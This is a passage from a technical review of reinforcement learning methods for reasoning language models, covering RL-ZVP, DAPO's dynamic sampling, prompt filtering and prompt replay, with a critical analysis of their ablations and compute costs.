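*No Prompt Left Behind* introduced a more selective method, RL-ZVP, short for reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts. It treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. In a zero-advantage group, it gives each token its own advantage, which depends on how uncertain the model was when it chose that token. Let H_t be the entropy of the model's probabilities for the token at position t, and H_max the highest such entropy in the rollout. The advantage is

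- αH_t if every rollout passed,
- −α(H_max − H_t) if every rollout failed.

The constant α scales the advantages, and 0.1 worked best. At that value, if the most uncertain token in a rollout has an entropy of 2 and a routine token has 0.1, their advantages are +0.2 and +0.01 in an all-pass group, and 0 and −0.19 in an all-fail group. Le and colleagues reason that uncertain tokens mark the points where a solution could branch, so they want to reinforce those choices when the solution works and leave them open for another attempt when it fails.

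With the same number of rollouts as GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training and tested it on three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.90% |
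| Ignoring all-fail groups | 47.75% |
| Ignoring all-pass groups | 47.25% |
| Plain +1 and −1 instead of entropy weights | 46.88% |
| GRPO | 46.79% |

All-pass and all-fail groups each seem to help a little. Plain rewards and punishments did almost nothing, while Sign produced large gains. The circumstances differed, however. Each update here used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, so there would usually be some mixed groups even if a high share had zero advantage. The plain version also changed both the strength and the pattern of the advantages, so it doesn't show that entropy is the right way to choose tokens.

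The gain is sensitive to α. Accuracy was 46.78% with α = 0.05 and 45.81% with α = 0.3, both slightly below GRPO. About 70% of the full method's lead in the table comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), adding RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO that replays earlier prompts raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across text, image and video benchmarks, on models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models on zero-advantage groups alone and reported that its own method, which estimates how likely each token is to be correct, beat RL-ZVP by an average of 3.2%. It argues that RL-ZVP may reinforce mistaken tokens because entropy is not directly connected to correctness. Both papers propose competing methods, but their results suggest that the original gains may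 not carry over to other models and training recipes.

### Reinforcing a group that passes

Training could use all-pass groups to protect skills the model already has. GRPO makes no reward-driven update on a solved prompt until one of its answers fails, so training on other prompts can weaken the skill in the meantime.

The main danger is a loss of variety. Making every sampled solution more likely takes probability away from solutions that weren't sampled, even if they are just as good. When a prompt's pass rate is 100%, the average push is zero and the update only strengthens whichever eight solutions were sampled. Repeated updates can narrow the model to a few kinds of solution. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse, in which a model's choices become so predictable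 that its rollouts hardly differ. RL-ZVP gives the largest positive advantages to the most uncertain tokens, where there is the most variety to lose. In Le and colleagues' larger run, entropy dropped sharply at first but levelled off after about 300 updates.

A passing answer can also rest on bad reasoning. In *DRIFT*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed models using flawed arguments to guess correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Rewarding the whole group would reinforce those arguments, so *DRIFT* reduces the weight of passing rollouts on very easy problems.

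*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead raises the sampling temperature for prompts that have stopped producing a signal. This makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, so that the rollouts for each prompt differ again. The paper reports better accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

### Punishing a group that fails

A failed answer gives the model something to avoid but no correct answer to learn from. Luo and colleagues show that when training lowers the probability of a sampled token, it raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of which one is right.

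Suppose a model chooses between three next steps with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the last is correct. It samples the first and fails. One large update against that choice lowers its logit by 0.4 and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are 44%, 44% and 12%, so the other wrong step gains 14 percentage points and the correct one gains only two.

Penalising a failed solution also penalises its correct parts. If eight rollouts set up an equation correctly and then make different slips, training makes both the setup and the slips less likely. In a mixed group, the passing rollouts would contain the same setup, so the updates to it would largely cancel. RL-ZVP makes this worse in one respect, because it penalises the model's most confident tokens hardest, including routine algebra and grammar. However, a token the model was almost certain to choose has a score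 close to zero, which limits the damage.

Finally, an all-fail group may be the result of grading errors. If the reference answer is wrong, or the verifier rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, a model that answers correctly every time will produce an all-fail group. GRPO ignores that group, but a method that compares rewards with a fixed baseline penalizes all eight correct answers.

Several methods therefore bring in a correct solution from outside the group. *DRIFT* saves successful rollouts from earlier in training and uses them to guide the model when the current group has none. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) builds on a method in which a stronger teacher model grades each token of the student's rollouts. On all-fail prompts, these grades were persistently negative and gave the student little guidance towards a correct solution, so the paper added training on correct solutions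 written by the teacher.

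## Dynamic sampling in DAPO and later training recipes

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method for keeping zero-advantage groups out of the training batch. The team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, first tried to match DeepSeek's results by training Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO. That run reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. In March 2025 the team published a revised algorithm, their code and about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers that a program can check easily.

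DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization) drops GRPO's KL penalty and makes four other changes, including dynamic sampling. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. A token-level loss weights every token equally, whereas GRPO averages within each rollout first, which gives tokens in long rollouts less weight. A length penalty that grows gradually replaces the abrupt penalty for rollouts that hit the length limit.

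### Filling the batch

Dynamic sampling generates more groups than the update needs and keeps only the mixed ones:

```
for each training step:
    buffer = empty
    while buffer holds fewer than N groups:
        draw a batch of prompts from the dataset
        for each prompt:
            sample G rollouts from the current model
            score every rollout with the verifier
            k = number of rollouts that pass
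            if 0 < k < G:
                add the group to the buffer
    compute the advantages within each group in the buffer
    update the model on the buffer
```

Yu and colleagues used N = 512 and G = 16, so each step trained on 8,192 rollouts, split into 16 successive updates of 512 rollouts each. A rollout could be up to 20,480 tokens long. The model stays fixed while the buffer fills, so all the groups in a step come from the same version of the model. When the rule discards a group, its prompt stays in the dataset and can produce a mixed group on a later visit.

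### The AIME 2024 ablation

Yu and colleagues published one score for each stage of the recipe. Each row adds a component to everything above it, and each score is an average over 32 attempts at the test:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + ignoring rollouts that hit the length limit | 36% | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | +2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | +3 |
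| + token-level loss | 42% | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | +8 |

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain, 8 of the 20 points, but it was added to a recipe that already had the other components. Its effect on plain GRPO could be larger or smaller. For instance, Clip-Higher makes a model's rollouts more varied, which can change how many groups contain both passes and failures. Adding the components in a different order might have divided the 20 points differently among them.

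The result is also uncertain because the table gives one score per version and no range. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 8 points equal 2.4 problems. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces the effect of luck in any one attempt, but two training runs with identical settings can still end at different scores.

The last row also changes the amount of data, because dynamic sampling makes the trainer generate more rollouts per step and train on more mixed groups. The ablation has no run with a larger batch and no filter, which would have shown whether the filter itself mattered. The extra rollouts also add computation to each step, so the claim that DAPO beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps doesn't mean that it used half as much computation.

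### A larger batch, not a curriculum

Let q be the share of randomly drawn prompts that produce a mixed group, and let g be the update from one group. Plain GRPO averages over the whole batch, including the zeros, so its expected update is

q × E[g | mixed].

Dynamic sampling averages over mixed groups only, so its expected update is

E[g | mixed].

The two point in the same direction, but the second is 1/q times as long. DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, rescales updates, which cancels much of that difference.

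Dynamic sampling does change the number of useful groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of three types of prompt, A, B and C, with pass rates of 2%, 50% and 90%, and the group size is 8. A plain batch of 512 prompts then has about 292 mixed groups. If training raises B to 90% and C to 99% while A stays at 2%, the number falls to about 136. Dynamic sampling keeps it at 512 throughout, so the update doesn't get noisier as the model masters its training problems. To match this, a plain batch would need about 900 prompts at the start of the run and about 1,900 later.

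Dynamic sampling doesn't change the mix of problems the model learns from, though it can look like a curriculum that deliberately selects them. In the original A, B and C dataset, the filtered batch is 58% B, 33% C and 9% A. The groups that contribute to a plain GRPO batch have the same proportions, because the A groups that the filter removes would have had no effect. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO concentrates training on medium-difficulty problems and throws away the hard ones, but this bias exists with or without the filter, because it comes from giving every prompt the same small number of rollouts.

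*Reinforce-Ada* instead adapts the number of rollouts to each prompt, to give hard prompts a better chance of producing a signal. This does change the balance between prompts. In the simplest version, the trainer redraws a zero-advantage group from the same prompt until it contains both passes and failures, as Bay and Yearick did in the simulation that needed 3.5 times as many samples. A, B and C would then each supply a third of the batch.

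In groups of eight, redrawing from the same prompt until a group is mixed takes an average of 25 rollouts (54 for A, 8 for B and 14 for C). Replacing discarded groups with fresh prompts takes an average of 14 rollouts per mixed group. Redrawing from the same prompt also never ends if the model can't solve the problem at all.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's dynamic sampling, with the same group size, batch size and dataset, but enlarges the advantages of rare correct answers on hard prompts. Dynamic sampling alone gives those answers no extra weight.

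### When filtering changes the direction

The equivalence with a larger batch holds only if prompts are fresh and randomly drawn, and the discarded groups would have contributed exactly zero. It fails if a trainer deletes a prompt from the dataset after one zero-advantage group. With groups of eight, prompt A would have an 85% chance of being deleted on its first visit, before the model could learn from it, and prompt C would have a 43% chance. Later batches would then come from a different set of problems.

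Some trainers may stop sampling before the buffer is full to save time. If they average over the mixed groups they have, the expected direction of the update stays the same, but the number of mixed groups varies between updates. An update from 100 groups has about 2.3 times as much noise as one from 512, and it can move the model just as far.

A more serious bias arises if the trainer starts more groups than it needs and takes the first ones to finish. Short rollouts finish first, so problems that need long reasoning would be underrepresented. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, treats this as one of the main constraints on its training system, since the longest rollouts can take up to five times as long as the shortest. Mistral's generators run continuously and keep unfinished rollouts when the model's weights change, so the long ones still reach the trainer,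 though later.

A group in which every answer passes can still affect the update if the loss or the reward has other terms. A KL penalty is one such term, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) also notes. DAPO has no KL penalty, but it does have a length penalty, and its filter counts correct answers instead of comparing total rewards. If all 16 rollouts are correct and a few are close to the length limit, the rewards differ, and plain GRPO would push the model towards the shorter answers, whereas DAPO discards the group.

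Removing such extra terms can make training more stable. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. On hard problems, entropy grew out of control. Excluding zero-advantage groups from both terms reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it, and training was most stable without either term.

### The cost of refilling

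To fill a batch with N mixed groups, the trainer has to sample N/q prompts on average. The table gives the cost of 512 mixed groups for the dataset of equal parts A, B and C, before and after the improvement described above:

| Pass rates | Group size | Mixed groups | Prompts sampled | Rollouts | Compared with a plain batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 50%, 90% | 8 | 57% | 898 | 7,182 | 1.75 times |
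| 2%, 50%, 90% | 16 | 70% | 735 | 11,754 | 1.43 times |
| 2%, 90%, 99% | 8 | 27% | 1,930 | 15,437 | 3.77 times |
| 2%, 90%, 99% | 16 | 41% | 1,239 | 19,828 | 2.42 times |

Dynamic sampling takes more compute as the model learns to answer more prompts correctly every time. In the DAPO run, the share of such prompts kept increasing during training.

These figures assume that the trainer stops as soon as the buffer is full. If it samples in rounds of 512 prompts, it needs two rounds on the original dataset with either group size, and so twice as many rollouts as a plain batch. With groups of 16, about 200 mixed groups would be left over.

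Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training. In a system that waits for every rollout before it updates the model, a few very long rollouts determine how long generation takes. Most of the hardware may be idle by the end, so it could generate the extra rollouts then without adding much time.

That argument works if the extra prompts start in the same round and the hardware has room for them. But the published algorithm starts another round only after scoring the previous one, so each refill means waiting for another set of long rollouts. The argument doesn't apply to systems such as Mistral's, which keep their generators busy all the time. There, a 43% increase in rollouts takes about 43% more generator time. In every case, the extra tokens use computation that could have gone to other work.

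Their second argument is that the model needs fewer steps. They report that it reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, even though each step involved more rollouts. Kim and colleagues provide a separate test. They counted the rollouts that GRPO and DAPO needed to reach a target accuracy, which in most settings was GRPO's best score. Their version of DAPO always sampled three times as many prompts as it needed. Dividing their totals by the number of rollouts per step gives the number of steps:

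| Model size | Rollouts per prompt | GRPO rollouts | DAPO rollouts | GRPO steps | DAPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 15.97 million | 42.02 million | 975 | 855 |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.56 million | 2.70 million | 190 | 110 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 4.10 million | 4.92 million | 500 | 200 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.97 million | 4.49 million | 960 | 730 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 0.73 million | 1.69 million | 355 | 275 |
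| 8 billion | 16 | 0.63 million | 1.26 million | 310 | 205 |

DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, needed 12% to 60% fewer steps to reach the target in these six settings, but 1.2 to 2.6 times as many rollouts. In two other settings, it never reached the target.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAPO. Kim and colleagues were testing a rival method. Sampling three times as many prompts as the batch needs wastes rollouts whenever more than a third of the groups are mixed. At a mixed share of 57%, the trainer would generate 219 mixed groups for a batch of 128 and discard 91 of them. Stopping when the batch was full would have required fewer rollouts.

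### Filters in later recipes

Many later recipes keep the filter, but they differ in whether they replace the groups they drop:

| Recipe | Groups dropped | Replacement | Prompts × rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | No passes or all passes | More prompts, until the batch is full | 512 × 16 |
| Magistral | All advantages zero | Later groups from a continuous stream | – |
| ScaleRL | All rewards equal | None | 48 × 16 |
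| Olmo 3 | All rewards equal | More prompts, to keep the batch size constant | – |

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, presents its replacement method, active sampling, as a more efficient form of DAPO's dynamic sampling. Like Dr. GRPO, Olmo 3 doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

Mistral also filtered its mathematics problems before training, and its procedure shows the danger of removing problems permanently. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an existing model and removed problems that the model never solved or solved too often. This filter would remove a problem with a 1% pass rate 85% of the time. Mistral therefore trained a stronger model on the remaining problems and used it to grade the original collection again, which recovered difficult problems that the weaker model had failed to solve. Of 501,000 problems in a suitable format, 38,000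 remained.

The largest test of filtering comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training choices, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. For each run they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

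R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

ScaleRL drops zero-advantage groups and averages over the rest without refilling the batch. In early experiments, this raised the fitted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues then took the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. When they put zero-advantage groups back in the batch, the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the original, about the variation they found between three identical runs. A small effect is expected from the algebra, since dropping these groups without replacing them adds no information and only changes the number the trainer divides by.

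They left out DAPO's refilling because they considered its effect similar to that of a larger batch. It also didn't suit their system, where each generator had to fill a fixed share of the batch, so one that drew many zero-advantage groups could delay the others. When they tested the DAPO recipe, they sampled 80 prompts instead of 48 and dropped the zero-advantage groups, which still left more than 48.

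Their experiments with batch size suggest how much refilling might help. Raising the batch size from 512 to 768 rollouts moved the ceiling from 0.605 to 0.610, well within the margin of error. Raising it to 2,048 moved the ceiling to 0.645, but C_mid grew from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours. For the A, B and C dataset, refilling enlarges the batch by a factor of 1.4 to 1.75, which is closer to the increase from 512 to 768. A gain as large as DAPO's 8 points would be surprising from a larger batch alone, although the models, problems and measures differ.

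ScaleRL's second rule does act as a curriculum. The trainer removes a prompt for the rest of the run once the model's recorded pass rate on it reaches 90%, on the assumption that a prompt that has become easy usually stays easy. This rule also raised the ceiling in the early experiments. But after one group of 16, the recorded pass rate is a rough estimate. Prompt C, with a true pass rate of 90%, has a 51% chance of removal after its first group, and a prompt with a true pass rate of 80% has a 14% chance. If training on other problems later weakens the model's skill on a removed prompt, the trainer won't detect it.

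Smaller ablations give mixed results. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), plain GRPO averaged 71.2% across four benchmarks, and GRPO with filtering and refilling averaged 70.6%. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found that dropping zero-advantage groups made accuracy on new problems steadier during training, although the training reward looked much the same. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more compute without improving accuracy. However, the rule it describes can remove a group's correct answers and keep the wrong ones. DAPO removes only whole groups, so the result may not apply to it.

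Refilling takes the most computation for agents, which work through many steps in a software environment before they receive a reward. Zhu and colleagues trained coding agents with a recipe modelled on DeepSWE, a 2025 method for software engineering tasks, and added DAPO's filter without refilling. On average, 26 of the 64 groups in each batch were mixed, containing both passes and failures, for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 31 were mixed for a 32-billion-parameter model. In their mathematics runs, 61 to 66 of 128 groups were mixed. Filling the smaller coding model's batch would have taken about 2.5 times as many rollouts, and a training step already lasted almost 27 minutes.

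*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, avoids discarding large amounts of data by making zero-advantage groups less common. Getting the model to explore more widely cut the share of these groups by 17%, and after further changes about 5% of groups still had equal rewards for all responses.

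## Choosing and adjusting prompts to keep pass rates in the middle

The idea of training at medium difficulty is older than its use with language models. In 2018, Florensa and colleagues trained simulated robots with a system that proposed goals the robots could reach sometimes but not always. A later method called "sampling for learnability" ranks training tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Foster and colleagues applied the same score to language models. Bae and colleagues connect the idea to a theory from education that students learn most efficiently from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

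To choose prompts with pass rates near 50%, we first have to estimate the pass rates. The only direct way to do this is to sample rollouts from the current model, which is usually the slowest part of training. Methods for choosing prompts therefore differ mainly in where their estimates come from and how many rollouts they use to get them.

### Filtering once, before training

The method that uses the least compute is to estimate each problem's pass rate once, before training. A reference model attempts every problem several times, and the developers keep only the problems with medium pass rates. The filter adds no compute during training.

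The estimates go out of date as the model improves. Suppose training multiplies the odds of passing by nine on every prompt, which raises prompt B from 50% to 90%. Prompts that a filter kept at the start because their pass rates were between 20% and 80% now have pass rates between 69% and 97%. A prompt that the filter rejected at 5% would now be useful at 32%, but it is no longer in the dataset.

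Bae and colleagues compared plain GRPO with fixed filters that kept problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. They used 1,100 worked solutions to teach Qwen2.5-3B to reason, then trained it on mathematics problems with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Plain GRPO averaged 26.3% on five benchmarks. Filtering by the pass rates of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised the average to 28.4%, but filtering by the starting model's own pass rates gave no improvement. When the problems were also ordered by difficulty, the average was 27.8% with the larger model's pass rates and 26.7% with the starting model's.

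The larger model's pass rates worked better than those of the model being trained, possibly because they were closer to that model's pass rates in the middle of the run. The larger model solved the problems more often than the starting model did, but less often than the fully trained model did.

### Filtering during training

Bae and colleagues proposed a filter that uses the current model instead. The trainer generates a group of 16 rollouts, keeps the group if its pass rate lies between two thresholds, and otherwise replaces it with a group from another prompt. DAPO's dynamic sampling is the same filter with the widest possible band. The table gives the average score on the five benchmarks for each choice of thresholds:

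| Groups kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| All except groups with no passes | 24.9% | – |
| All except groups with no failures | 24.2% | – |
| All mixed groups | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| Pass rates of 10–90% | 28.4% | – |
| Pass rates of 20–80% | 29.8% | – |
| Pass rates of 30–70% | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| Pass rates of 40–60% | 29.9% | – |

For the 3B model with all mixed groups, the paper reports an average of 27.3%, but the five scores in that row average 28.1%. With the corrected average, removing the zero-advantage groups accounts for almost half of the improvement from 26.3% to 30.1%, and narrowing the band accounts for the rest. On the 7B model, narrowing the band produced most of the improvement.

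The results for one-sided filters suggest that chance may play a large part. The average fell by 1.4 points when only the groups with no passes were replaced, and by 2.1 points when only the groups with no failures were, even though either change increases the share of mixed groups and so should help or at least do no harm. The total reward included points for format and language, so the removed groups may have had some effect on training. If that effect was small, the drops were mostly chance, and differences of about 2 points elsewhere in the table could be chance too. The 3B model's largest gain on AIME, from 3.3% to 13.3%, is three more problems out of 30.

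The filter adapted to the model as intended. In the run with a 20–80% band, the model's average pass rate on the selected problems stayed near 50%. When Bae and colleagues tested the starting model and the fully trained model on the same batches, the later batches were harder for both. A fixed filter can't raise the difficulty in this way.

Filtering groups by pass rate requires extra sampling. In a dataset with equal numbers of A, B and C and a group size of 16, keeping every mixed group takes 1.43 times as many rollouts as a plain batch. Keeping only groups with pass rates of 30–70% raises this to 3.2 times, and a 40–60% band raises it to 5.5 times. Even for prompt B, whose true pass rate is 50%, the observed pass rate falls outside the 40–60% band 45% of the time. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the 40–60% band overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates,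 but filling its batches took so many rollouts that training was slower than with wider bands.

A narrow band also discards groups that would have contributed to the update. A group with 4 passes out of 16 has 87% of the GRPO weight of an even split, but a 30–70% filter throws it away after the trainer has generated all 16 rollouts. Discarding such groups can be worthwhile if updates take a lot of compute, since each update then uses better groups, but when rollouts take most of the compute, it makes more sense to train on them.

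### What two passes in eight can show

If a prompt produces two passes in eight rollouts, its estimated pass rate is 25%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65%. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% gives exactly two passes 15% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 50% does so 11% of the time, so this result barely distinguishes between them. Four passes in 16 rollouts give the same estimate with a narrower interval of 7% to 52%.

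This uncertainty matters when the trainer uses the result to choose which prompts to sample later, because the next group of rollouts may have a quite different pass rate. It doesn't matter for a filter that only determines whether to train on the same eight rollouts, because the weight of a GRPO update depends on how many rollouts in that group passed, and that count is exact.

Luo and colleagues note that pass rates from 8 or 16 rollouts can vary widely between passes through the dataset even if the model hasn't changed. *DRIFT* therefore keeps a moving average for each problem:

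new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest pass rate.

A larger α makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect real changes. With α = 0.8, if a problem's pass rate jumps from 10% to 50%, the estimate reaches only about 30% after three more visits. In a large dataset, those visits may be thousands of steps apart.

*DRIFT* uses the estimate to give less weight to passing rollouts on very easy or very hard problems. The boundaries depend on τ, the highest acceptable probability of a zero-advantage group. For groups of size G, the lower boundary is 1 − τ^(1/G), and the upper boundary is 100% minus the lower one. With τ = 10%, the medium range is 25% to 75% for groups of 8 and 13% to 87% for groups of 16.

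### Using the record of earlier groups

Training already produces pass rates, and a trainer can use them to choose later prompts without generating extra rollouts. GRESO, a 2025 method, uses past rewards to predict which prompts will again produce zero-advantage groups. It skips these prompts only with some probability, so that a prompt the model has since learned to solve can come back. According to Baroian and Berger, GRESO needs far fewer rollouts to converge, but it can update its statistics only after a full pass through the dataset. It also doesn't favour prompts with pass rates near 50% over other prompts that give a signal.

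Sha and colleagues tested GRESO in their own trainer and found no early benefit. In the first ten steps, 41% of groups had zero advantage with GRESO, compared with 38% when the trainer picked prompts at random. But ten steps used only 80 groups from a pool of 250 problems, so GRESO had little or no history to use. The comparison is weak evidence of GRESO's value in a long run.

Baroian and Berger's own method, Prompt Replay, brings useful prompts back sooner. After each step, the trainer stores every prompt with a pass rate between 25% and 75%. It draws up to three-quarters of each later batch from this store, starting with the prompts closest to 50%, and the rest from the full dataset. The trainer waits at least ten steps before reusing a stored prompt, and returns it to the store only if its new pass rate is still in range. After 15 reuses, the prompt leaves the store. The current model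 writes new rollouts each time a prompt is reused.

Baroian and Berger used 16 rollouts per prompt, which is too few to rank medium prompts reliably by their distance from 50%. A prompt with exactly eight passes has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75%, which covers the whole range of the store. The method can still separate medium prompts from very easy and very hard ones.

Baroian and Berger compared Prompt Replay with the training recipe from Olmo 3, using Llama-3.2-3B on one dataset and Qwen3-8B on two. Prompt Replay produced fewer groups with no passes and larger advantages. Its accuracy on six benchmarks rose faster at first, then levelled off. In the two comparisons where they ran the baseline for longer, it plateaued about 2 points higher than Prompt Replay.

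They suspect that training with these settings reused too few prompts too often. When the store supplies its full share, only 8 of the 32 prompts in a batch come from the full dataset, so in 100 steps the model sees at most 800 new prompts instead of 3,200. If variety matters more later in training, this reuse would explain both the fast start and the early plateau.

An experiment with different waiting times could have tested this explanation, but Baroian and Berger rejected the experiment as invalid after concluding that the model they used, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improves almost regardless of the training problems. Waits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps all gave similar results, and training on the same 32 problems at every step worked at least as well as training on the full set of 13,000. Their main comparisons used other models but had only one run per setting.

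The savings also depend on the hardware. Baroian and Berger doubled the number of processors for generation when they trained Qwen3-8B on the harder dataset, because the rollouts were longer. These processors were partly idle during updates, so avoiding useless rollouts no longer made training much faster.

### Estimating pass rates before the first rollout

Methods that rely on past rollouts have no data at the start of training. ThinkPrior, which Sha and colleagues propose, starts with pass rates from a smaller model. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct attempted each of 250 MATH problems 16 times, and its pass rates guided which problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on.

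The trainer represents its uncertainty about each pass rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, act like counts of passes and failures. The small model's 16 attempts count as only four, because a different model produced them. If the small model passed half of them, α and β both start at about 2. Whenever the trainer uses a problem, it adds the new passes to that problem's α and the new failures to its β.

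The trainer then ranks problems by the expected probability of a mixed group:

U = 1 − (α)_G/(α + β)_G − (β)_G/(α + β)_G,

where (a)_G stands for a(a + 1)…(a + G − 1). With α = β = 2 and groups of eight, U is 0.89. After a group with four passes, α and β are both 6 and U rises to 0.97. If the trainer knew for certain that the pass rate was 50%, U would be 0.99. The score therefore favours problems with well-known pass rates over equally promising problems that the trainer knows less about.

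This preference makes early mistakes harder to correct. If the small model fails a problem 16 times, U starts at about 0.1%, and the trainer gets no new evidence about the problem until it happens to select it. Sha and colleagues found 76 problems on which the larger model had more than an 80% chance of producing a mixed group, meaning its pass rate was between about 18% and 82%. The small model had always passed or always failed 21 of them. By step 30 of one run, the trainer had used 69 of the 76, including at least 14 of those 21.

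Across 16 runs per method, ThinkPrior cut the share of zero-advantage groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same method without the small model's estimates. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.7 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from −2.2 to +3.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned more.

ThinkPrior can also save rollouts when the trainer refills its batch. Over 60 steps, DAPO generated 8,256 rollouts on its own and 7,381 when ThinkPrior chose the candidates, a reduction of 10.6%. Both versions averaged 60.5% on MATH-500 over three runs. Rollouts in zero-advantage groups fell by almost 1,200, but the net saving was 875 because the last round of each refill produced more mixed groups than the batch could use.

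However, the small model had to write 4,000 solutions before training began. If compute per solution is proportional to model size, these took as much compute as about 1,700 solutions from the larger model, so the method would recover that compute during the second run on the same problems. Sha and colleagues don't measure this break-even point.

The benefit fades as training continues. The counts include rollouts from earlier versions of the model, so a problem that has become easy still looks useful because of its old failures. With 250 problems, ThinkPrior eventually wasted slightly more rollouts than the version without the small model's estimates. With 1,200 problems and 200 steps, it still wasted fewer, with 5,085 rollouts in zero-advantage groups compared with 6,099.

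### Spending more rollouts on some prompts

A trainer can also test prompts with a few rollouts each, then decide how to allocate the rest. Suppose it has 24 rollouts to divide among prompts A, B and C. To estimate their average gradient most reliably, it can borrow a rule from survey sampling and sample each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of a single result. When the length of a rollout's score is unrelated to whether it passes, that standard deviation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The rule then gives A about 3.6 rollouts, B 12.8 and C 7.7.

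To find rare solutions, a trainer would instead spend all 24 rollouts on A. This raises the chance of a mixed group from 15%, with eight rollouts, to 38%. It is worthwhile only if a single pass on A teaches the model more than a dozen ordinary passes on B do.

According to Baroian and Berger, SPEED-RL (2025) uses additional rollouts to test how difficult each prompt is and selects prompts with a high signal-to-noise ratio. Pilot-Commit, from Kim and colleagues, also tests prompts first. In their experiments with 64 rollouts per prompt, the trainer draws 384 prompts, three times as many as it needs, and samples 16 rollouts for each. It keeps prompts with pass rates between 12.5% and 75%, then generates 48 more rollouts for each of 128 of them. The update uses all 64 rollouts for each selected prompt, including the 16 from the test.

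The range is skewed towards hard prompts because pass rates usually rise during training. A prompt with a 15% pass rate will probably move into the middle later, while one at 85% is already moving out of it.

A step costs 384 × 16 + 128 × 48 = 12,288 rollouts. GRPO uses 8,192 for the same batch. DAPO with the same 384 candidates uses 24,576, because it samples all 64 rollouts before it decides which prompts to keep. Kim and colleagues' comparison of the rollouts needed to reach a target accuracy also included Pilot-Commit:

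| Model size | Rollouts per prompt | GRPO | Pilot-Commit | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 15.97 million | 10.57 million | 1.5 |
| 4 billion | 64 | 2.50 million | 1.66 million | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.56 million | 1.04 million | 1.5 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 4.10 million | 2.15 million | 1.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.97 million | 1.93 million | 1.0 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 0.73 million | 0.51 million | 1.4 |
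| 8 billion | 16 | 0.63 million | 0.47 million | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 0.52 million | 0.51 million | 1.0 |

The method helps less with small groups. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the test uses eight of them, so a step uses twice as many rollouts as GRPO, and rejecting a prompt saves only the other eight.

On the 14-billion-parameter model with 64 rollouts per prompt, a step took 299 seconds with Pilot-Commit, 248 with GRPO and 453 with DAPO. At those speeds, reaching the target takes about 15 hours with Pilot-Commit, 34 with GRPO and 25 with DAPO. Pilot-Commit gets part of its speed by running the test for one step at the same time as the remaining rollouts for the previous one, so the test rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model.

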